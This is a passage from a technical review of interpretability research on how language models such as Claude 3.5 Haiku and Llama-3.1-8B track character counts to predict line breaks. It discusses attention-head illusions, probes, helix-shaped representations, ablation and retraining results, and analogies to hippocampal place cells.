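Searches for specialized heads do not always succeed. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looked for heads that carry character information when open models such as Qwen2.5-3B count letters in a word. Patching produced only small effects, below 5%, scattered over many layers, and no head with an interpretable attention pattern stood out. This may be because training involves wrapping text far more often than counting letters, or because patching heads one at a time can miss work that many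 heads share. Haiku's counting heads might also have looked unimportant in such a test, since each supplies only part of the curve.

### A string that misleads the heads

If Haiku measures lines from the last newline, a string that draws the heads' attention away from the newline should disturb the measurement. To find such a string, Gurnee and colleagues looked at the counting heads in a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the string "@@" instead. In git diffs, which show changes to a file, this string marks the start of a changed section, and code can follow it on the same line. It makes sense to count that code from the marker instead of from the newline.

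The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, where it has no such meaning, and kept the line lengths the same. The heads attended to "@@" as well as the previous newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break as it had before. The researchers compare this to visual illusions in which arrows at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. They suggest that in both cases a normally useful cue leads to a wrong estimate when it appears where it doesn't apply.

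Any odd string in the middle of a sentence might upset a prediction, so they repeated the test with 180 two-character strings, half of them a character repeated twice. They inserted each one at the same two positions. Most strings changed the newline's probability, originally 0.79, only moderately, and the newline remained the most likely token. Repeated characters had no clearly different effect from mixed pairs. A few strings disrupted the prediction much more, and most of these were delimiters or came from code, including ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@" itself.

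The strings that distracted the counting heads more also tended to affect the newline prediction more. The researchers plot this correlation but give no coefficient.

In a further test, Haiku had to say which of two texts was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one of them could change the answer, regardless of the order of the choices. When the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, Haiku chose the alternative. This is to be expected if Haiku measured the text from "@@" onwards. The result is more specific than the effect on line breaks, because if "@@" merely confused Haiku, there would be no reason for the answer to depend on the length of the text after it.

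The illusion is good evidence because the researchers predicted it from the behavior of the heads. But it is weaker evidence than a full causal test, because inserting a string changes more than the attention of a few heads. A pair of braces or vertical bars also suggests that the text is code or a table, where the line width may not apply. Such a string could shift the heads' attention and separately make a line break less likely, which would produce the same correlation.

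Two interventions could separate these effects. The first would keep "@@" in the text but force the counting heads to attend as they did without it. If the newline prediction recovered, the distraction would be the cause. The second would leave the text unchanged and move the heads' attention to an ordinary word in the middle of the line. The researchers report neither intervention, nor any ablation of the counting heads. Their interventions on the count subspace show that Haiku uses the count, but not that these heads supply it.

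The attention they describe also runs from one newline to another, so it is part of how Haiku measures finished lines. In the line-break example, "@@" may therefore mislead Haiku about the line width more than about the character count. A width estimate that is too small could make Haiku miss the end of the line rather than break earlier, because the boundary heads respond only when count and width nearly match. If the width came out as 25 characters, a count of 42 would be well past the match.

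### What remains unexplained

Haiku seems to measure the length of finished lines much as it counts characters in the current one, but with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because, when the current token is itself a newline, a head that usually attends to the last newline has to attend to the one before it.

The paper leaves open how the model combines the lengths of several lines into one line width. It mentions two possibilities, the maximum over all lines and a moving average that gives recent lines more weight. In the Gettysburg example, the first four lines have 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters. The maximum is 40, which is the correct width. A moving average that gives half the weight to the newest line ends at 37.5, which is too low, because lines can fall short of the limit but normally don't exceed it. However, a moving average would recover faster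 than the maximum after a single overlong line, such as one with a web address, and would adapt if the width changed partway through a document.

The model may also never compute one line width for the whole text. The boundary heads can attend to any earlier newline, so they could detect separately, for each finished line, when the current line approaches the finished line's length.

Results from Llama only partly answer the question. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the stored lengths of two earlier strings, they always set both to the same value. Setting one to 10 and the other to 24 would be more informative. If the model uses the maximum, the next string should end at 24 characters. If it averages the two equally, the next string should end at 17. If it uses only the latest string's length, swapping the two values should change the result.

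Todd and colleagues found that ordinary training on newline prediction reduced Llama-3.1-8B's error from 32.9 to 6.8 characters with only one to three earlier lines in context. Those few lines therefore contain much more information about the width than the original model uses. The original model may combine them poorly, or it may not yet treat the text as having a fixed width, which it would have learned to do from the training.

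Gurnee and colleagues also did not study how Haiku handles uncertainty about its own count. An error of five characters makes little difference when 30 characters remain, but when eight remain it can change whether " aluminum" seems to fit. Ideally, the model would be less confident about a line break in the second case. They also did not study what happens when several next words of different lengths are plausible. If "tin" and "aluminum" were equally likely and only "tin" fit, the right prediction would divide the probability between "tin" and a newline.

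One piece of evidence suggests that Haiku can account for more than the next token, as it would have to for words of several tokens. Its vocabulary includes tokens with no width, such as one indicating that the next token starts with a capital letter. Some break predictors fire on such a token when the word after it, such as "Aluminum", is too long for the line. The marker itself always fits, so in these cases the model must take the following token into account. The researchers did not determine whether it does the same for ordinary long words.

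## Tests of the count curve in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can only look for the same curve in other models. Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech studied five model families. Todd and colleagues studied line breaking only in Llama-3.1-8B, but they also removed its count curve and retrained it. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether the curved shape matters.

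### Which models break lines correctly

T-Tech selected 1,000 web documents that had no newlines of their own and filled at least ten lines after wrapping. It wrapped them all to 150 characters. At each place where a line should end, it checked whether the model's most likely next token contained a newline.

| Models | Correct newlines |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all four sizes | 12.3–19.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
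| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9–75.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1–78.1% |

Size matters among the smallest models, but it does not explain the differences between families. Pythia-410m beats GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, by 44 percentage points with about a quarter of its parameters. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from the training text. This is plausible, since Pythia's training text, the Pile, includes source code, emails and court opinions, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages. But the two families also encode token positions differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training text.

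The score ignores newlines that a model predicts too early. A model that only counted tokens could estimate its position only to within about 16 characters at the end of a 150-character line. It could hardly choose the right word boundary three times in four, as Gemma-2-9B does, without also predicting many newlines in the wrong places. The high scores therefore suggest that these models track characters, but counting the misplaced newlines would make the case much stronger.

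### Later layers and fewer dimensions

T-Tech fitted a linear regression probe at every layer of seven of the models to find the character count. At the layer with the best probe, it averaged the activations for each count and ran PCA on the averages. The typical errors below are calculated from the $R^2$ values, assuming that all counts up to 150 are equally common.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Typical error (characters) | Variance in three components |
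|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

In Haiku, the same kind of probe has a typical error of about five characters after layer 1. The probes in the open models are all much less accurate, and none of these models has its best probe in the first two layers. Their probes also do worse than multiplying the number of tokens in the line by 4.5, which would give an $R^2$ of about 0.93. The probes alone therefore do not show that these models represent characters rather than tokens.

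A more accurate probe does not mean better line breaking either. Qwen3-8B has one of the most accurate probes and predicts 62.5% of the newlines. Every Gemma 3 model that T-Tech tested predicts more, including Gemma-3-4B, whose probe is far less accurate. A linear probe may miss much of the information that Gemma-3-4B has about its position.

The results in later layers may partly reflect the choice of test texts. Gurnee and colleagues used 28 line widths, but T-Tech used one. At a fixed width of 150, a count of 140 always means that ten characters remain, so a probe for one quantity can use the other. Haiku represents the number of characters remaining only after its boundary heads have compared the count with the line width. If open models work similarly, some of the probes' accuracy in middle layers could come from the result of that comparison. Repeating the measurement with mixed widths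 would separate the count from the number of characters remaining.

The curve also takes up fewer dimensions in the six stronger open models, where three components hold 94 to 98% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues needed six to reach 95% in Haiku. A fourth component raises the share from 93.9 to 97.6% in Gemma-2-9B, but in the other strong models the later components add little and their plots look less regular.

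An open model could have Haiku's extra bends on individual tokens and still show only three components in its averages, because averaging over tokens weakens waves that repeat over short distances when the model's estimate of the count is wrong. If the estimates are off by 16 to 20 characters, as the better probes' errors suggest, a wave that repeats every 150 characters keeps 70 to 80% of its amplitude in the averages, while one that repeats every 50 characters keeps only 4 to 13%. The probes' errors probably overstate the models' miscounts, however, since a probe also picks up unrelated noise.

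In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, where interventions on the count have the most effect, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the average activations form something like a straight line, with the later positions bunched together. The smooth spiral appears only at layers 18 to 22, around T-Tech's best layer, and gains extra grooves by layer 26. So the model may not use the count in the layer where the geometry is clearest.

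The hill-shaped features that T-Tech found in public dictionaries match Haiku's more closely. In GPT-2, which rarely breaks lines correctly, more of the features respond near the edges of the line.

### A period close to the wrap width

T-Tech also measured how fast the curve turns. It plotted the average activations in the first two principal components, calculated each point's angle around the center, and fitted a straight line to the angle as a function of the character count. The slope gives the period, which is the number of characters in one full turn.

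| Model | Average turn per character | Steps in the main direction | Fitted period (characters) | $R^2$ of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94° | 99.2% | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.90° | 97.7% | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.76° | 80.0% | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 1.82° | 57.7% | 177.1 | 0.894 |

T-Tech labels the period in tokens, but its position index counts characters. GPT-2's curve reverses direction at almost every other step, which is consistent with its poor line breaking. Among the stronger models, steadier rotation is not associated with better performance. Gemma-2-9B's curve rotates less steadily than Qwen3-8B's, but Gemma-2-9B predicts many more newlines.

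Three unrelated models have almost the same period, about 155 characters, which is close to the 150-character width at which T-Tech wrapped the text. Either the models all learned a code that repeats at that interval, or the period reflects the range that T-Tech measured.

The second explanation is plausible because PCA can produce waves from data that have no periodic pattern. An appendix to *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives the example of Brownian motion, a random walk. Each wave completes a fixed number of cycles over the series, so a longer series gives longer waves. The researchers trusted the turning points in their PCA plots only because a separate measurement showed the same trends.

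A simple example shows how little the fitted period reveals. Take an arch that never goes all the way around:

$$x = \cos\frac{\pi c}{150}, \qquad y = \cos\frac{2\pi c}{150}.$$

This arch is part of the parabola $y = 2x^2-1$. As $c$ goes from 0 to 150, the angle from the center changes by 270 degrees, or 1.8 degrees per character. T-Tech's straight-line fit would give the arch a period of about 170 characters with an $R^2$ of 0.987. All three numbers are close to those for the language models, although the arch has no repeating rotation. If the same arch covered 75 characters instead of 150, its fitted period would be 85.

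For Llama-3.1-8B, the average turn of 1.94 degrees per character implies a period of 186 characters, while the straight-line fit gives 155. The two figures would match on an ideal helix, but an arch would produce this kind of difference. The figures differ because the curve turns faster in the middle of the range than at its ends, and the straight-line fit gives more weight to the middle.

The third component of Llama's curve rises almost steadily, as it would on a helix, so the curve is not simply this arch. But a helix that makes less than one turn is hard to tell from any other bent arc. The fixed line width could also help close the loop, because the beginning and end of a line are both near a newline. If the model represents that similarity, the end of the curve will bend back towards its beginning. The period would then come from the model, but it would describe the page layout rather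 than a general code for counts.

The obvious check is to refit the period at widths of 75 and 300. Todd and colleagues ran a test similar to the one at 300. They used probes to choose three directions in Llama's layer 5: two for the cosine and sine of the count, with a period of 155, and one for the count itself. In these coordinates, an ideal helix explains 69% of the variance of individual tokens for counts from 20 to 150. The share fell to 18% when they included counts up to 300, because the curve does not make a second turn.

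The helix fits well in the lower range partly because the researchers trained two of the probes to produce its waves. The failure in the upper range is more informative, because a code with a real period of 155 characters should give a count of 200 nearly the same angle as a count of 45. The researchers trained the probes only on counts up to 150, so a second turn in other directions is still possible, but there is no evidence for one. A helix therefore describes one stretch of Llama's curve well, but the description doesn't extend to longer lines. If Llama compares position and width by rotation, it must do so differently beyond 150 characters.

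### Removing the count from Llama

Todd and colleagues tested whether Llama uses the curve by removing the top three principal components of the average activations at layer 5. At a line width of 150 characters, the mean error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, and the increase was larger for wider lines. Removing three random directions had no effect. Setting the components to their average instead of zero gave similar results.

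This repeats the main causal result from Haiku in an open model, with fewer dimensions. As in the Haiku experiment, the random baseline is weak and the ablation does not test the curvature separately.

In a second ablation, removing the three probe directions instead of the principal components had surprisingly little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, although the error grew at larger widths. A probe points in the direction from which the count is easiest to predict, which may differ from the direction in which the count moves the activations most. If other information also varies strongly along that second direction, it adds noise, and the trained probe tilts away from it. Removing the probe's direction then leaves most of the count in place.

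This matters because Todd and colleagues used the probe directions, not the principal components, for their main experiment, so they reshaped the curve in coordinates that the original model barely depends on when lines are of ordinary width.

### Training only the internal helix

The experiment asked whether correcting the curve would improve line breaking without any training on newlines. The researchers trained a LoRA, a small correction that they added to the model's frozen weights, in layers 0 to 5. The training set had 1,600 documents, each wrapped to a random width between 20 and 150 characters. For a count of $v$, the target was the point

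$$u_v = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{155},\; \sin\frac{2\pi v}{155},\; \frac{v}{155}\right),$$

after the researchers had rotated and scaled the helix to match the original model's averages. With $\hat\mu_v$ for the current average at count $v$ and $\mu_v$ for its target, training minimized

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V} \frac{\lVert \hat\mu_v - \mu_v\rVert^2}{r_0^2} + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} - 0.5\right)^2 .$$

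Here $V$ is the set of counts, and $r_0$ measures how widely the original averages were spread. The first term moves each average to its place on the helix. The second pushes the scatter $\sigma$ of individual tokens around their average toward half of its original value $\sigma_0$. Leaving out the second term raised the final error only from 7.3 to 7.8 characters, so most of the benefit does not depend on reducing the scatter.

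The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the text, using the same adapter, documents and number of steps. They also tried other internal targets:

| What the training targets | Mean error (characters) |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| The next token (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the probe directions | 7.3 |
| The count itself, through one linear probe | 7.9 |
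| Ideal circle, without the count direction | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged, in the probe directions | 9.0 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged, in the top three components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix, in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the top three components | 13.2 |

Without any reward for correct newlines, the helix achieves about 70% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. With five or more earlier lines in the context, the two methods differ by 0.4 characters. Most of the remaining gap is in short contexts, presumably because a target for the character count does little to teach the model to infer the line width.

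The plain count probe achieves 90% of the helix's improvement, so most of the benefit comes from training the model to represent the right quantity. The helix's remaining advantage of 0.6 characters is larger than the variation between training runs, about 0.1. But the researchers tuned the size and scatter of the target for the helix and reused those settings for the line and the circle, which may have favored the helix slightly.

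This result undermines the claim that training needs a curved target, but it does not test whether Llama's later layers need a curved input. Training through one probe controls the activations along only one direction, so the model can keep its curve, or even sharpen it, while the count becomes easier to read along the probe.

The targets in the principal components are more relevant to that question, but the evidence from them is mixed. An ideal helix there brings almost no improvement, even though the ablation showed that the model depends on these components. The same helix in random directions does better. Enlarging the model's own curve in the principal components lowers the error to 9.6 characters, and enlarging it further lowers the error to 7.8. One explanation is that later layers have adapted to Llama's actual curve, including its irregularities, so moving the points onto a perfect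 helix gives those layers inputs they are not adapted to. In that case, the shape would matter, but an ideal helix would not be the right shape.

Putting a helix in three random directions produces almost half the benefit, even though there is no reason to expect the original model to read the count from those directions. This suggests another source of improvement. To place the activations on the helix, the adapter has to get better at calculating the count in the early layers, and the rest of the model may then benefit through the directions it already uses.

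### What the mean error leaves out

The distribution of errors does not suggest that the retrained model counts more precisely, even though the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Near the correct line end, all three models (original, fine-tuned and helix-trained) perform similarly. The original model's average is high largely because it predicts a minority of newlines 40 to more than 100 characters too early. The helix-trained model predicts early newlines more often, but usually much nearer the right place.

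A model does not need a finely resolved curve to avoid breaking a line 80 characters too soon. Some of these early newlines may not be counting errors, because the researchers removed the documents' original newlines before wrapping them, and a model could reasonably predict a paragraph break where the original text had one. The mean error is therefore weak evidence for or against the main argument for curvature, that it keeps neighboring counts distinguishable.

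The improvement also extends beyond the range where the helix fits. In tests with widths up to 300 characters, the helix-trained model beat the original in 95% of the combinations of width and context length. Yet its fit to the helix, which is 93% for counts up to 150, drops to 34% when higher counts are included. Part of the improvement on wide lines could come from avoiding premature newlines at low counts, where the helix does fit. Even so, better line breaks don't require a regular helix along the whole line.

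### Where the improvement is

Copying the three helix coordinates into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9 characters, whether they came from the retrained model or the ordinarily fine-tuned one. This is weak evidence against the helix, because removing those coordinates hardly harms the original model at ordinary widths, so overwriting them with better values was unlikely to help much. A more informative test would copy the three principal components, which the original model does use.

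Todd and colleagues looked for the rest of the improvement by finding the directions in which the activations of the original and helix-trained models differ most, then copying only those directions into the original model. At layer 5, copying 16 directions raised the error to 16.1 characters, and copying 64 had almost no effect. Lowering the error to 9.3 took 1,024 of the 4,096 directions. At layers 14 to 20, 64 directions were enough for the same result.

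The training thus changes layer 5 in many small ways, which later layers turn into a more compact difference. The researchers did not determine what that difference represents. In a parallel experiment on month arithmetic, they trained the model's representations of the starting month and the number of months to add. The useful changes mostly encoded the sum, which the training had not targeted. By analogy, the difference in line breaking would be a better estimate of the characters remaining, but this is a guess.

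Helix training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5% and its score on school math problems from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning left both scores nearly unchanged. Reshaping the count apparently disturbed other information in the same layers, which makes it harder to attribute the better line breaks to the helix alone.

To find out whether Llama needs the curvature, researchers would have to remove it while keeping the count. They could flatten the curve within the principal components, keep neighboring counts equally far apart, and retrain only the early layers. If Llama still broke lines correctly, it would not need the curvature. Otherwise, the next step would be to look at the attention heads that read the curve. In open models, the only detailed evidence about such heads comes from the countdown heads that Dunefsky and colleagues found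 in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

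## How far the comparison with place cells goes

Gurnee and colleagues liken the ten count features to place cells on a straight track, the features that detect the end of a line to boundary cells, and the widening of the receptive fields to the way brains represent numbers. They call the parallels "suggestive" and add that the analogies are not perfect.

### Place cells on a track

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971, after recording neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. A place cell fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's *place field*. In a small enclosure, a cell usually has a single field, as Lian and Burkitt (2021) note in *Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs*. Cells next to each other in the brain have fields in different places, so a local group of cells can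 cover the whole enclosure.

As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another, and two cells fire together where their fields overlap. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) describes the hypothesis that these overlaps preserve the layout of the environment, so that spike timing alone would reveal it. The same reasoning applies to Haiku's count features. If each feature overlaps only with its neighbors, and the last never fires together with the first, the quantity they represent must have two ends. A researcher could infer this without knowing that the features count characters, so this reasoning might help with unlabeled groups of features.

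To read the animal's position from many cells at once, researchers can average the centers of the place fields, weighting each by its cell's activity. *Attractor neural networks storing multiple space representations*, a model of the hippocampus from 1998, uses an average of this kind:

$$\hat c = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, p_i}{\sum_i f_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of cell $i$ and $p_i$ the center of its field. The formula also works for the idealized count features with peaks at 45 and 55 characters. At a count of 49 their activities are 0.81 and 0.59, and the weighted average is 49.2.

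The comparison holds well for the local, overlapping fields and the way they jointly specify a position. The sources of the information differ more. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) describes place cells as receiving input from the senses, mainly vision, and from the animal's own movements. Adding up movements leads to growing errors, which only outside cues can correct. Haiku has only the equivalent of the movements. It adds up token lengths between one newline and the next, with no landmark to indicate that it has reached character 60.

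Franzius and colleagues also note that on linear tracks most place cells depend on direction, so a cell that fires on the way out may not fire on the way back. Haiku processes every line from left to right, so the comparison is only with place cells in a rat running in one direction.

### Boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues describe boundary cells as neurons that fire at specific distances from a wall. For this they cite Solstad and colleagues (2008), who studied border cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region that supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Border cells fire when the animal is right beside a wall, including a new wall that experimenters put into the enclosure. *Boundary vector cells*, found in the subiculum, another neighbor of the hippocampus, match the description more closely. Each one fires most when a wall is at a particular distance from the animal in a particular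 direction.

Haiku's boundary heads also come in families with different preferred distances. They follow the boundary when it moves, because one rotation works for many line widths. A count feature instead responds to the distance from the start of the line, mostly regardless of where the line ends.

The order of the computation is less similar. In an influential model of the hippocampus, boundary vector cells feed into place cells, and an animal's distances from several walls together determine which place cells fire. Haiku instead computes the position first and then the distance from the boundary, which it can get only from the lengths of earlier lines because there is no wall to detect. The features therefore resemble boundary cells in what they respond to, but this gives no reason to expect a similar mechanism in the brain.

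### Widening and the sense of number

Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening to number perception rather than to place cells. They cite Dehaene (2003), who argued that number-tuned neurons in monkeys have tuning curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. They also cite Piazza and colleagues (2004), who scanned people's brains while showing them many displays with the same number of dots. When the number changed, the response in part of the parietal cortex depended on the ratio between the old and new numbers.

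A logarithmic scale makes a definite prediction, which is that a field's width should be proportional to the count at its center. The ranges that Gurnee and colleagues give for individual features don't fit this well:

| Approximate receptive field | Width | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 45 characters | 25 | 2.25 |
| 35 to 55 characters | 20 | 1.57 |
| 45 to 65 characters | 20 | 1.44 |

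On a logarithmic scale, the last column would be constant. These readings can't rule out a logarithmic scale, because they are rough and come from one part of the line, and the widening is clear only over the whole range. But the published result matches only a general tendency, not the law that makes number perception distinctive.

Different causes predict that the fields widen at different rates as the count grows. If they widen because independent errors in token length add up, their width should double between counts of 30 and 120. If the model represents counts on a logarithmic scale, their width should quadruple. Fitting a width to each of the ten tuning curves would be a simple way to test these predictions, but Gurnee and colleagues report no such fit.

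The tasks also differ, since all the dots in Piazza and colleagues' experiment were visible at once, while Haiku's count builds up token by token. *Time cells* may be a better comparison, although Gurnee and colleagues do not mention them. These neurons, also in the hippocampus, fire one after another during a delay after an event, and the later ones tend to have wider fields. Time since an event accumulates from a definite start, like the number of characters since a newline. If growing error causes the widening in both time cells and Haiku's features, this comparison would explain the widening, which the comparison with place cells does not. An animal that can see landmarks can correct its estimate of its position anywhere along a track, so there is no general reason for its place fields to widen steadily from the start.

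### Several fields, different maps

In large spaces, many place cells have several separate firing fields, while each of Haiku's ten count features has a single peak. However, Gurnee and colleagues tested counts only up to 150.

In simulations, Lian and Burkitt trained a layer of model hippocampal cells on the activity of model entorhinal cells. Most cells learned a single place field when the layer had enough of them, but more learned several fields when it had too few. By analogy, a dictionary with too few features to represent the character count might contain some that fire at two different places in the line. Ringing in the count vectors could cause this, since a feature with a low threshold would also respond where the similarity rises again. Nobody has reported such count features in Haiku, and the three dictionaries that Gurnee and colleagues compared were evidently large enough to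 avoid them.

*Remapping* also limits the comparison. When a rat moves to a different room, some place cells stop firing and others develop unrelated fields. Two cells whose fields overlapped in the first room may have fields far apart in the second. The closest parallel in Haiku is the set of three features for counts of about 20 to 45, which respond differently to the line width. But all three keep their positions in the line, so changing the width alters which features are active without changing their order.

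This test is limited because the synthetic texts were all wrapped prose. A better test would record the same features in source code, tables and email to see whether their peaks stay in the same places. Evidence from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct suggests that they would, since its countdown heads represent lengths in nearly proportional ways across quite different kinds of text, which is unlike remapping.

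Place cells are also part of what neuroscientists call a *cognitive map*, which an animal can use to plan a route it has never taken. A place-like code for one quantity is not evidence that language models build such maps in general. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a parallel prompt about another family. Models that could do the task treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so they had stored family roles separately from names. But they had stored the relationships mainly as links between pairs of people, which they combined when a question required it. Qin and colleagues contrast this with a global coordinate system in which every person has a position. The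 count curve is a coordinate system, but it only covers positions within a single line of text.

### A recorded neuron and a fitted feature

The most basic difference is that a place cell is a neuron in the animal, whereas a count feature is part of the dictionary used to analyze Haiku. The neuron fires whether or not anyone analyzes the recording, and other neurons receive its output. Haiku never computes a count feature's activity when it predicts a token.

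The type of dictionary can affect the shape of the features' fields, whereas an electrode has no comparable influence on the shape of a place field. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* maps which feature responds most strongly at each point of the space around Llama-3.1-8B's weekday activations. Some dictionaries divide this space by angle and others along flat boundaries, consistent with their encoders' formulas.

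It is fairer to compare place cells with the position-tuned neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B, since both are parts of the system itself. It is also fairer to compare the count curve with the joint activity of many place cells, though their geometry differs. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so the raw activity patterns for two places never have a negative cosine similarity. If each cell has one narrow field, the patterns for any two distant places share no active cells, so their similarity is zero, without the ringing seen in the count curve. The hippocampus can represent places this way because it has a great many cells, whereas Haiku fits 150 counts into about six dimensions.

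### Why non-negative units tile a curve

Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, offer a theory of why so many neurons have local, overlapping fields. A network receives inputs $x_t$ and responds with activities $y_t$, none of which may be negative. The aim is for similar inputs to produce similar responses:

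$$\min_{y_t \ge 0}\ \sum_{t,t'} \big(x_t\cdot x_{t'} - \alpha - y_t\cdot y_{t'}\big)^2 .$$

If the similarity of two inputs is above the threshold $\alpha$, their responses should have a positive dot product. If it is below $\alpha$, the target dot product is negative, but non-negative activities cannot give a dot product below zero, and they give zero only when no unit responds to both inputs. Each unit therefore tends to respond only to inputs that resemble one another, and on a simple curve those inputs form a single stretch. Without the threshold and the requirement that activities be non-negative, the best solution is a projection onto the leading principal components, with no local fields.

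For inputs evenly spaced around a circle, Sengupta and colleagues studied a simplified version of this problem. A unit with its field centered on the angle $\varphi$ then has the activity

$$u_\varphi(\theta) = A\,\big[\cos(\theta-\varphi) - \cos\psi\big]_+ ,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ sets negative values to zero and $\psi$ is half the width of the field. This is the top of a cosine wave, cut off at the sides. The formula satisfies a necessary condition for the best solution, and in simulations the units learned the same shape. Substituting it into that condition shows how the threshold determines the width:

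$$\alpha = \frac{\cos\psi\,(\psi - \sin\psi\cos\psi)}{2\,(\sin\psi - \psi\cos\psi)} .$$

Each field covers half the circle when the threshold is zero, a third when it is 0.45, and a sixth when it is 0.84.

Sengupta and colleagues' main theorem assumes a symmetry that can map any input to any other. The character count has no such symmetry. For less regular shapes, they argue only that local fields should still work if each is narrow enough that the curve looks nearly straight within it. They left uneven sampling for later work.

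Simulations fill part of this gap. *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) shows fields that tile two spiral arcs, which, like a line of text, have ends. In *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026), a related method tiles a ring whose points are unevenly distributed. The approach also works on a curve in a high-dimensional space. In *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019), 100 units trained on 71 photographs of a shoe, rotated in steps of five degrees, tiled the range of angles.

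### Do sparse dictionaries meet the conditions?

A sparse dictionary shares one condition with this theory, since its features are never negative. But its training rewards it for reconstructing activations and has no term for preserving similarity. If $D$ is the matrix with the decoders as its columns, and $f$ and $f'$ are the feature strengths for two activations, then

$$x\cdot x' \approx f^\top D^\top D\, f' .$$

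The similarity between activations matches the similarity between feature strengths only if the decoders are orthogonal, and Haiku's are not. Two distant counts can activate entirely different features, so that $f\cdot f' = 0$, and still have similar or opposed activations, because the similarity between decoders alternates between positive and negative as their counts get farther apart. A code of the kind Sengupta and colleagues describe would discard this remaining similarity, but a dictionary has to keep it to reconstruct the activations.

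The sparsity penalty favors local features. Requiring activity to be nonnegative does not force a dictionary to tile the curve, since two features per axis could also reconstruct it.

The similarity theory would also be hard to apply to whole activations, because it assumes that all the inputs lie on the manifold, whereas a token's activation is a sum of the count and many other things. The activations of two tokens at the same count, one in a text about cooking and the other in a text about law, could be less similar than those of two tokens at different counts in the same text. Units that responded to overall similarity would then sort tokens by topic. A dictionary can separate the count from the topic because it describes each activation as a sum of features.

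The model by Lian and Burkitt is closer to a dictionary. It uses *non-negative sparse coding*, which minimizes

$$\tfrac12\lVert x - A s\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_i s_i \qquad\text{with } s \ge 0,\ A \ge 0 .$$

Here $x$ is the activity of the entorhinal cells, $s$ is the activity of the hippocampal cells, and $A$ is the connections between them. This is almost the loss of a standard sparse dictionary, except that the connections, like the activities, cannot be negative. The hippocampal cells also compete until their activities settle, whereas a dictionary's encoder computes its features' activities in one pass.

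The simulated environment was a one-meter-square box. Some of the inputs came from model *grid cells*, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points in a hexagonal pattern. When the grid cells were varied enough, 100 model hippocampal cells each learned a single place field, and together these fields tiled the box. The hippocampal cells could also learn place fields when Lian and Burkitt replaced the grid cells with cells whose activity varied smoothly but randomly from place to place. The tiling can therefore arise from different kinds of input, as long as the input contains enough information about position.

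A model by Franzius and colleagues separates the two stages even more clearly. They generated video from the viewpoint of a virtual rat and passed it through layers trained to find slowly changing features. The output encoded the rat's position, but each unit responded in many places. Place fields appeared only after a final linear transformation chosen to make the activity sparse.

This closely matches the relation between Haiku's curve and its features. In both cases, a sparse code with local fields is computed from a spread-out code for position. But Franzius and colleagues propose that the brain performs the sparse step, whereas the researchers studying Haiku added it themselves. If these models are right, sparse coding explains why count features look like place cells. That explanation also weakens the case that Haiku itself resembles a hippocampus, since the sparse code belongs to the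 dictionary.

*A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* applies the sparse-coding layer of Lian and Burkitt to remapping. The layer receives input from two parts of the entorhinal cortex, joined into a single vector. Sparse coding of this combined input can in principle produce units that respond to particular combinations of place and context. Sparse coding of mixed inputs might also explain why some of Haiku's features depend on both the count and the line width.

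### From place cells back to waves

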